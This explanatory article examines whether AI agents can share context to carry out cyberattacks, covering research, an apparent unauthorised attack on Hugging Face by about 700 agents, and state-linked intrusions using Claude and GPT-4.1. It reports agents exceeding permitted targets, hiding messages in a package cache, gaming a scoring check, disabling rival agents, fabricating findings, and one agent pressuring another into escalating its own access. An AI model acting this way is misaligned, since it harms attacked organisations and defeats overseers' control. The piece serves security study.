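# Can AI models working together share context to carry out attacks?

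## What it means for AI models to share context in an attack

Some researchers forecast that running copies of AI models will share findings, passwords and plans, allowing them to attack computer systems as if they were one attacker. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents did something close to this when they together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The AI company OpenAI had started the agents in separate test runs and meant to keep them isolated. The count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

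AI models share context when one program writes text in a place where another program reads it. The forecast is hard to judge mostly because it depends on how the text affects the program that reads it, and on who arranged for that program to read it.

### Instances, agents and context

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same parameters at once. Running an instance doesn't change the parameters, so they can't carry what one instance reads or works out to another. An instance's only other source of information is its context, which is the text it can take into account at a given step. The context includes its instructions, the documents and tool results it has received, and what it has written so far. When two instances of the same model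 start separate tasks, they therefore have the same training, but neither has the other's work in its context.

An agent is an instance that can use tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and implies nothing about understanding or intent.

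Shared parameters make agents behave alike, which can mislead an observer. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name. Their shared model is enough to explain this, without any messages between them. Someone who saw 18 agents attack the same target at the same moment might likewise suspect coordination when the agents only shared a model. Similarity probably also lets agents convey more in short messages. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, may already have the missing background.

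### How context passes from one agent to another

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, define an agent compactly, as a map from its context c and its working notes m to an action a and updated versions of both:

(c, m) → (a, c′, m′)

An agent chooses an action, either using a tool or giving a final answer, based on its context and notes. The choice is probabilistic, so the same context and notes can lead to different actions. Other agents are not a direct input to this choice, so agent A can influence agent B only if something A does ends up in B's context.

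AI agents can share context through a shared store, which is any place that several agents can write to and read from, such as a file system, a forum or a package cache (a server that keeps copies of software for reuse). Suppose agent A discovers a working password and uses a tool to write it to the store in a line of text, s. When agent B later uses a tool to read the store, B's context grows from c to c + s, and its next action depends on the longer text. B can then log in instead of spending the next hour looking for a password. The models' parameters don't change, and A need not still be running when B reads the line.

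The July attack included a real transfer of context between agents. The agents had turned a package cache into a message board, a shared store that agents use for messages without permission. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted an encoded file of its notes there for a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer read the file and, in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, noted that it did not need to inspect a particular piece of source code because its predecessor already had. The predecessor also passed on a mistake. It told the newcomer that the program scoring their test would reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. Hundreds of agents went on to work around this supposed check, which OpenAI did not run, as far as METR could establish.

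### Why long tasks push information out of the window

A context has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens, short pieces of text that are often less than a word. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the model's own output and reasoning count towards it. That is the length of several long books, but the agent transcripts that METR studied often ran to many millions of tokens each. Qi and colleagues conclude from their definition that, because the window bounds c, any task whose state outgrows the window must keep its long-lived information somewhere else.

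Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary, as the main way to manage context in long runs. An agent can also write notes to a file and reread them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which the lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside the context window at the start, because the system cuts off the context once it passes 200,000 tokens.

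Anyone with access can read the notes an agent stores outside its context window. An agent that has lost the original text has to rely on its notes much as any other reader would, and another reader may find them first. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI described cases of this in training. Agents wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as an external memory or to test some system, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. Notes also remain after their author loses its memory of writing them. In July, faults repeatedly reset agents to earlier states, but their posts stayed on the message board.

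Suppose agent A has a context window of one million tokens. It spends three days examining a company's network and produces five million tokens of commands, results and reasoning. A can hold at most a fifth of this record in its window at once. Near the end of its run, it writes a 5,000-token summary, one thousandth the length of the full record, and leaves it in a shared store for agent B, whose window is the same size. The summary takes up 0.5% of B's window.

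B receives A's conclusions: two passwords that work, a list of machines already searched, and a plan for the next step. This lets B start roughly where A stopped, but without nearly all of the evidence behind those conclusions. "Machine 7: nothing useful" could describe an hour's search or a single failed command. The summary also leaves out any uncertainty A didn't record, and any strange reply A passed over that might have meant something alongside B's own findings. If the full records remain in the store and the summary gives their location, B can consult them, but reading them fills its own context window. Two hundred summaries of this length would fill that window before B had done any work, so a group of several hundred agents has to select among the summaries or summarise them again, losing more information each time.

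Sharing context should therefore help most when agents need to share little of it. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by the research group Epoch AI, raises the possibility that groups of agents will offer large gains only on tasks that divide into parts needing little common context, though Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks do divide that way. An intrusion probably includes some work that divides easily, such as searching a thousand machines, and some that is hard to divide because each step depends on the exact result of the last.

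### Who arranged the cooperation

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), which warned of "coordinated swarm attacks", defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that may hold private information and that interact directly or by changing a shared environment. This definition covers both agents built to cooperate and agents that just happen to interact. Its breadth suits a research field but is too wide for judging the forecast, because it combines three situations in which responsibility lies in different places.

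In the most familiar arrangement, a person directs an agent team, a group of agents that a person or a product has set up to work together. One agent, the orchestrator, usually divides the task and gives the parts to subagents. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a feature like this, which is off by default. One session leads and assigns work, while the others work in their own context windows and send each other messages. When a criminal uses such a team to attack a company, the criminal has chosen the victim and set up the agents' communication channel, and the agents do the work.

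A team of agents can also exceed its instructions. A person sets up the team and authorises its communication channel, but the agents take a harmful step the person never asked for, such as breaking into a server to fetch a file they need. In the nearest experiment, Anthropic asked three instances of one model to move the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. They were rivals, so the experiment is evidence of how far agents will overstep a task, but not evidence that they do so jointly. Outcomes also varied by model, with 98% of Claude Mythos 5 runs ending in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or did not settle.

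A collective is a group of agents that began cooperating without anyone setting them up to do so. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of such a collective "acting offensively without authorization". However, OpenAI had trained its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that their use of improvised channels grew out of that training.

Agents that somebody assembles and aims at a target are a team, while a collective has no such person directing it. Who gives orders to whom among the agents doesn't distinguish the two, since some agents in July handed out assignments to others just as an orchestrator would. People also use the word "collective" loosely. OpenAI expects criminals and other hostile groups to adopt "agent collectives" and aim them at chosen organisations, but those would be teams in the sense used here. The distinction matters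 because a developer can refuse service to the person directing a team, whereas defence against a collective has to rely on isolating the agents and watching what they do.

### Six tests for the forecast

An incident can involve many agents and still say little about shared context. Six questions bring out how much it says.

1. Was there a working channel? Text from one agent has to arrive in the context of another. A place where it could arrive is not enough: METR found that the first personal mailbox on the July message board never received a message.

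2. Did the information change what the receiver did? The newcomer that skipped an inspection passes this test. Eighteen agents that hit on one name do not, because they would have done the same without any message.

3. Did the agents divide work or hand it on? Agents can trade tips while each pursues its own task from beginning to end. The forecast is about joint work, in which one agent does a part so that another need not, or continues what another began.

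4. Did the attack harm a real system? Much of the research uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice target to recover a hidden piece of text. As Qi and colleagues say of their own tests, such exercises leave out defenders, the effort to keep a foothold, and movement from one machine to the next. They are evidence of ability only.

5. Did sharing achieve more than the same effort without sharing? A hundred agents may outdo one simply by doing more work. On a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself. A fair comparison holds the budget and the tools equal, as Qi and colleagues set out to do. There may also be gains that no budget buys. In July some agents arranged for information about the scoring program to reach the message board after they had submitted their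 answers, when their own runs were over. A lone agent could never have used it.

6. Who chose the target? If a person did, the incident may show that agents can attack jointly, but it cannot show that they would do so unprompted. In July the agents had permission to attack only the practice programs in their test, and picked Hugging Face themselves.

The evidence for these answers is uneven. A company can usually establish the harm from an intrusion using its own logs, but it can seldom tell from them what was in an attacking agent's context, or what the agent would have done without it. METR could investigate these questions because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But it had to use other AI agents for most of the reading, and it warns that these agents were often unreliable and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attackers were.

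## Before November 2025: Early forecasts and the first agent teams

Researchers predicted that AI agents would cooperate in attacks before anyone had built agents capable of it. Schroeder de Witt, citing 2018 work by Brundage and colleagues, describes fleets of "cyber-agents" that coordinate in real time to enter a rival's networks and stay there with little human oversight. No language model could operate a computer that way in 2018. In 2023, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced multi-agent security as its own field.

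### What the forecasters argued and what they had seen

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, published a much fuller statement in February 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argued that large numbers of agents might make new attacks possible "via their very multiplicity and decentralisation". They compared this to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of weak machines swamp a server with traffic that no single machine could produce. They also pointed out that agents with limited access could each collect a harmless-looking fragment of information and assemble something sensitive from the pieces. Finally, they argued that agents could divide up a task and change the plan together during an attack, whereas human hacking teams can coordinate only as fast as people can, and botnets,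 which are networks of hijacked computers, follow fixed strategies.

The analogy with denial-of-service attacks reveals very little about shared context, because the machines in such an attack all do the same thing and have no information to exchange. It mainly shows what large numbers of machines can do. The argument about changing plans together is more relevant to the forecast, but in February 2025 it was a prediction. Hammond and colleagues called discussion of groups of advanced agents acting as one "necessarily quite speculative", and wrote in a footnote that they knew of no example involving agents built on language models. This is the only risk in their report without a case study. They still took it seriously because AI agents can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour more easily than ants or termites, which manage impressive joint work without these advantages.

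Schroeder de Witt's paper, published in May 2025, came closer to the present form of the forecast. It describes swarms of agents that "collaboratively probe for new vulnerabilities" and combine partial findings into a complete attack. Its opening illustration shows two malicious agents passing hidden messages on a shared message board while an overseer watches without noticing. Unlike the agents of July 2026, those in the illustration have been sabotaged with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

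The paper lists harmful behaviour that arises only from interaction between agents as a separate threat. Its evidence comes mostly from games, such as OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek, in which AI players found unplanned uses for ramps and boxes. It also cites an experiment in which language models exchanged hidden messages while an equally capable overseer monitored them. Larger models did this better. The experiment shows that models can communicate covertly, but none of the agents in these examples broke into a computer system.

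Schroeder de Witt also co-wrote the Hammond report, and the passages on swarm attacks in the two texts share most of their examples. The two forecasts are therefore not independent and should probably be counted as one.

### Three ways to build a team

As these warnings appeared, developers were building agent teams for ordinary work. Three designs are relevant here, and they differ in which text each agent receives.

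In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which an orchestrator read a user's question, wrote a task for each subagent and started three to five of them at once. Each subagent searched in its own context window and sent a condensed answer back to the orchestrator. The subagents had no way to coordinate, so they shared no context with one another. The orchestrator couldn't redirect them while they worked, because it waited for the whole batch to finish.

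A good deal of context was lost between the orchestrator and its subagents. When the orchestrator wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Every summary passed back up also drops detail, which Anthropic compares to a game of telephone, where a message gets worse with each repetition.

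Other systems give agents fixed roles and have them exchange messages or documents of a set kind. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined two that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, each role hands its product to the next, while ChatDev simulates the phases of design, coding and testing. A set format keeps messages short, but it leaves out whatever doesn't fit, and a misreading at an early stage can persist through all the later ones. A user asked ChatDev for a word game with a new word each day and got a program with a small fixed list of words. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev produced another one, along with some new errors. In another case, a chess program passed every review although it accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked little more than whether the code would compile.

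In the third design, peers write to a shared store and read what they need from it, without a relay. Anthropic recommended a half-way version in 2025, in which subagents save their full results to a file system and send the orchestrator only a short reference. Agents can read the original text, so nothing is lost in retelling, but they have to know that an entry exists, find it and decide whether to trust it. Anthropic also expected that agents working at the same time would have trouble keeping their results consistent and stopping errors from spreading. A later catalogue of failures, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), includes one that arises only among agents with separate contexts, in which an agent has an ability that the others need but never discover.

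The design also affects how well an attacker's team can withstand losing an agent. A team with an orchestrator stops if the orchestrator does, while agents that work from a shared store can continue after losing any one agent, as long as the store remains.

### Gains, costs and failures in ordinary work

Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal test of research questions. The team had an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 and subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, while the single agent ran Claude Opus 4. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

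The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reported that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. If those averages held on the research test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, and the 90.2% gain reflects both cooperation and the extra tokens. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Anthropic acknowledged that teams were a poor fit for tasks needing a lot of shared context, and wrote that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" in real time.

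Cemri and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams of agents often failed. They collected more than 200 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven systems. In the six systems whose results they charted, the share of failed tasks ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 and faced different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. The figures also don't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same tasks, although the researchers note that the gains of teams over single agents were often minimal.

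The study's account of how teams fail is more useful. Human annotators identified fourteen types of failure. At first they agreed little on how to apply them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they rewrote the definitions, they scored 0.92 and then 0.84 on new traces. A language model that they had checked against the human labels classified the remaining traces. About 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 37% from interactions between agents and 21% from poor checking of results.

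In one example, an orchestrator gave a subagent an email address and a password to log in to a phone application. The subagent had read in the application's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed. The orchestrator didn't ask why, and the login attempts kept failing until the task failed. Agents could usually communicate, but they did it badly. Outright withholding of this kind made up just 1.66% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's message only 0.17%. Agents far more often went ahead on a wrong assumption when they should have asked for clarification (11.65%) or repeated steps they had already completed (17.14%).

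Cemri and colleagues suspected that better models alone would not fix this, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. Their fixes had mixed results. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points, but many failures remained.

These failure rates matter less to an attacker than to a company that wants working software, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only some attempts to succeed. If failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, a team of agents that fails four times out of five can still be worth running.

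### Agent teams against practice targets

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested a team of AI agents on fourteen real vulnerabilities in web software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its makers did not intend, and a zero-day vulnerability is one that the people running the system don't yet know about. All fourteen had become public after the end of GPT-4's training data, so they were new to the model. The agents attacked copies of the software in a sandbox.

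A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager agent then chose among six specialists, most of them equipped with tools and documents for one type of vulnerability. The manager could also retrieve findings from earlier runs and use them to write better instructions. In one trace, a specialist gave up early on its first run, found a promising part of the site on its second and succeeded there on its third. The manager then sent a different specialist straight to that part of the site, where it succeeded on its first attempt. Context from one agent appears to have changed what another did.

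The team exploited about six of the fourteen flaws (42%) when it had five attempts at each. Single attempts succeeded 18% of the time. A lone GPT-4 agent that also had no description of the flaw succeeded about half as often as the team over five attempts, and less than a quarter as often on single attempts. Two conventional scanning programs found nothing, and neither did the team when it ran on the open-weight models Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5.

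The researchers then removed parts of the team to see which mattered. When they kept the specialists but called them at random, with no planner or manager, success over five attempts fell sixfold, to about 7%. That is well below the lone agent's result, so having several agents didn't help without something to direct them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the manager's contribution came from choosing the specialist and how much came from passing on information from earlier runs. Removing the agents' reading material also cut success on single attempts by more than half.

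Extra effort probably explains only part of the gain, since a run by the team cost $4.39 on average, against $3.52 for a lone agent given a description of the flaw. Each successful attack by the team cost about $24, while Zhu and colleagues estimated that a human expert's time to explore one website would cost $75. However, the sample was small, with fourteen flaws, and the researchers included only flaws they could exploit by hand. The test also ended with a single website, while intruders usually want to get further.

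*Incalmo* (2025) tested a much harder task, attacking networks of several machines, with a language model as planner. In its standard form, the planner hands each step to a conventional program, which carries it out reliably. When the researchers replaced all these programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the team succeeded in none of three test networks. When they replaced only one program at a time, the system could still succeed in all three, depending on which program it was. Each agent had only ten interactions per task, which may have been too few. Still, the results are consistent with a chain of dependent steps, in which a team can do poorly even if each agent is fairly good at its own step.

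### Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also combine models that never communicate. Developers train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests, while weaker models often comply but can't do the harder work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can give the capable model the difficult parts of a task, which it completes because they don't reveal the harmful purpose, and give the weak model the easy but plainly harmful part.

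In the researchers' main test on computer security, the models had to write working programs containing a deliberate flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain came from combining different models. The researchers generated the tasks with one language model and judged the answers with another, and they acknowledge that human experts would have been better judges. The jump from 3% to 43% is probably too large for judging errors to explain entirely.

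Both 2025 forecasts use this experiment as their main evidence for attacks by mixed groups of agents, and it supports less than that. Jones and colleagues define the attacker as a function:

a(M, τ, r) = (x, m)

The attacker uses the available models M, the transcript τ of everything so far and a test r for success to choose the next prompt x and the model m that will receive it. All the shared context is in τ, which the attacker holds. In these experiments, the attacker was a plan that a person had fixed in advance. The models did not know of each other and did not cooperate. The experiments show that a developer who tests each model alone will miss what it makes possible in combination with others. They also suggest how an orchestrator could misuse its subagents, by showing each one only a harmless-looking part of the task.

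### When the agents are the victims

Multi-agent security covers both agents that attack together and agents that come under attack. The two are easy to confuse because harmful text passes from agent to agent in both. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied agents under attack in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an engineer that controlled a robot. Once the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of the other five a message designed to trick the agents into causing an explosion. Some messages described a made-up emergency.

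Without a defence, the explosion happened in 23% of simulations on average across five OpenAI models, and in half of those with the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. The agent that received the message often passed it on in its own words, and other agents did the same until the message reached the engineer. The best defence, which reduced explosions to 10%, was to start each agent's history with a false memory of receiving a malicious message, refusing it and warning the others. Defences also tended to make agents refuse harmless but unusual requests, which is the "tax" in the title.

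The agents in this laboratory had a legitimate goal, and an outsider turned them against it by deceiving one of them, so none of them was a cooperating attacker. The study matters for the forecast because it shows that a message from a fellow agent can be enough to change an agent's aim as well as its information. A single agent with a bad idea might in the same way recruit others that would not have thought of it. Peigné and colleagues didn't test that, since the bad idea always came from a person.

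In an early experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the scorer was presented as another model, the Llama model tried to manipulate it in 4% of cases without being asked to. It never did so when the scorer was presented as a person. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The experiment involved one agent acting against another, with no cooperation between them.

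### What the evidence supported in October 2025

By October 2025, there was good reason to expect that people would soon direct agent teams against real organisations. Zhu's agent team already worked on single websites at a third of the estimated cost of an expert, and its builders expected a comparable agent to become three to six times cheaper within two years. Companies were selling the orchestrator design for ordinary work. The main doubt, given the *Incalmo* result, was whether a team could get through a whole network. The first espionage campaign with subagents became public in November.

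There was far less reason to expect a collective. Nobody had reported agents that began to cooperate on an attack without instructions, and the arguments that they might do so relied on evidence from insects, games and hidden messages. Giving the idea a low probability for 2026 would have been reasonable, though it turned out to be wrong. The evidence did not justify ruling it out. Hammond and colleagues had noted that, as far as they knew, developers tested the security of the best models only one at a time, which partly explained the lack of examples.

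Most of these numbers are out of date. GPT-4's success rates and the complete failure of open-weight models come from systems now several generations old, and researchers measured teams of much stronger models in 2026. Agents in Anthropic's Claude Code teams can also communicate with one another, which its subagents of June 2025 could not do. The 43% that Jones and colleagues found depends on a weak model that can do little alone, so an attacker with a better open-weight model has less need to combine it with a stronger one. In their test, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and gained only six percentage points with help from Claude 3 Opus.

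The types of failure have remained relevant longer than the failure rates. In May 2026, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still described agents whose agreement overrode a correct minority view, and chains in which later agents never checked whether earlier evidence had any substance. But Cemri and colleagues based their list of failures on teams with an orchestrator and a common workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, three of the list's fourteen types, including repeated steps, the most frequent type, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. The list is therefore a poor guide to how agents in separate runs would fail or succeed at working together.

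## November 2025 to April 2026: People direct teams of agents in real intrusions

By September 2025, people were using a team of AI agents to break into real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

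### How the GTG-1002 campaign worked

A human operator entered a target into a framework the group had built beforehand. The framework divided the attack into narrow technical tasks and gave them to Claude subagents, which had access to ordinary security-testing programs. Subagents surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws and tested them. Later they tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The framework tracked each attack's progress and combined results from many sessions.

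It's unclear how much of the orchestrator was a language model. Anthropic writes in one place that the framework used Claude to break attacks down into tasks, which would mean that a model decided what the subagents needed to know. Elsewhere, it calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system whose own logic held the state of the attack. In that case, a conventional program may have moved text between agents according to rules that people wrote.

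Claude passed context from session to session by writing structured files throughout. These listed the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the stage the attack had reached, so an attack could stop and resume days later without a person reconstructing what had happened. The files also made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

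However, the attackers deliberately limited what the agents knew. The framework kept a separate context for each target. Subagents received tasks without being told the wider purpose, so that each task looked legitimate by itself, much as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. An agent that knows more about the plan may do better work but is also more likely to recognise an attack and refuse. An attacker who uses a model like Claude therefore has a reason to share less context, though that reason would matter little with a model that doesn't refuse.

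### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based this on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure how often the AI succeeded or what share of the decisions it made. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic made the broader claim that AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign". The announcement also said at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

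The full report gives two examples of how much time people spent. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shortest reviews went with Claude's shortest runs and the longest with its longest, people accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the total time.

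People's share of the important decisions was much larger. They chose the targets and approved the step from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each attack.

The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and the one that needed the most human work. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but he said it was "not fully automatic".

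Claude also made errors that people had to catch. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of the information it presented as discoveries was already public. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, judged in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that checking Claude's work slowed the campaign. Such errors could do more damage in a team with shared records than in a single session, because every later session that reads a made-up password may act on it. Anthropic does not report whether that happened.

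### The sceptics' objections

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That answers the complaint for those firms, but the public still can't check Anthropic's account.

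Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how the chains of agents operated or how often people had to step in. This is the most damaging objection on the question of shared context, because without transcripts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether one subagent's finding changed what another did.

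Other critics doubted that the attackers could have got Claude to do so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users don't get the same results. Tentler appears to read the 80 to 90% as the share of requests that Claude fulfilled, which is not what Anthropic estimated. The attackers' false cover story and narrow tasks also explain some of Claude's compliance. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory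 capture".

Researchers also objected that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. This objection is partly compatible with Anthropic's account, in which people reviewed the work between phases. The same article reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

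Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that tools like Claude give attackers speed and scale, but she found it odd that a Chinese state group chose Claude when it could have used a private model. Anthropic was likely to notice what the group did with Claude, and Saade suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted to be seen. A group that ran its own model would not have appeared in any American developer's logs, so the known cases may be a poor sample of what attackers were doing.

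The campaign most likely took place, because Anthropic had its own usage logs and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's account is the only evidence of how autonomously the AI acted.

### Two companies' models against nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. They took 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. The evidence is better than for the previous large case because Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered records of the operation. Gambit announced the case on 24 February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group of people, while Check Point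 Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator.

The operator used Claude Code interactively to map networks, write attack programs and run commands. The operator's system sent data taken from the servers to GPT-4.1, which analysed it and produced structured reports in Spanish. Those reports then supplied the tasks for new Claude sessions. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial systems, adds that the intruders' central tool once inside a network was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. Claude wrote all of it and kept revising it as parts failed.

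Dragos writes that the two models "functioned as a coordinated capability". They did share context in one sense, since text from GPT-4.1 determined what Claude worked on next. But the operator built the pipeline that connected them, and neither Dragos nor Check Point Research describes either model addressing the other or choosing what to pass on. A conventional program that sorted the stolen data could have replaced GPT-4.1 without changing the pipeline's structure, though it would probably have done the job worse.

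Judging from the records, the operator also seems to have been closely involved. Check Point Research reports 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. If a person wrote most of those prompts, the operator intervened far more often than GTG-1002's did, although a prompt can involve much less than one of the "critical" decisions that Anthropic counted. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attackers also hacked several of the victims manually.

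Claude acted more independently inside a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker had asked it to survey the utility's office network. Without being told anything about industrial equipment, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the systems that monitor and control the utility's machinery, and rated it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and then tried many passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. Although a person had chosen the utility as the victim, the attacker had apparently not been looking for the server that Claude targeted. Dragos stressed that it had not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in any real attack on industrial systems.

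Using models from two developers also makes an attack harder to detect. Irregular had warned after GTG-1002 that each request in such a campaign looks like normal security work and that only the sequence reveals the intrusion. If an attacker spreads the sequence across several developers, each sees only part of it. In Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI could each observe only their own model's part, and the handover between the two models took place on the attacker's side. Check Point Research notes that all the operations it covered were discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or a developer's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences.

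Other intruders in the region used several models with less coordination between them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a break-in at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The attackers ran NextChat, an interface for putting questions to different models and comparing the answers. They appear to have asked the models for help whenever a script failed, then tried the next numbered version. In this kind of setup, the person at the keyboard probably carries any information that passes between models.

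### When agents push each other

People directed the agents in all these intrusions. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, examined agents whose standing instructions did not mention security. Irregular built a working network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave routine office tasks to agents based on publicly available models.

The first experiment copied the design of Anthropic's 2025 research system, with a lead agent and an analyst under it. A user asked for the name of the company's next chief executive, which appeared only in a restricted document. The analyst found the document but could not open it, and told the lead agent. But the lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer and to have analysts work around obstacles creatively. It put growing pressure on the analyst, claimed that the board was furious, and ordered the analyst to exploit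 any vulnerability it could find. The analyst found a flaw in the document system, gave itself administrator access and returned the name.

The idea of attacking arose in the exchange between the two agents, whereas an outsider supplied the harmful idea in the simulated laboratory of Peigné and colleagues. Irregular did influence the exchange by writing the lead agent's forceful instructions, but it argues that developers commonly use such language to get better results. The lead agent contributed pressure but no technical knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence of how one agent can change another's aims than of what agents gain by pooling their findings.

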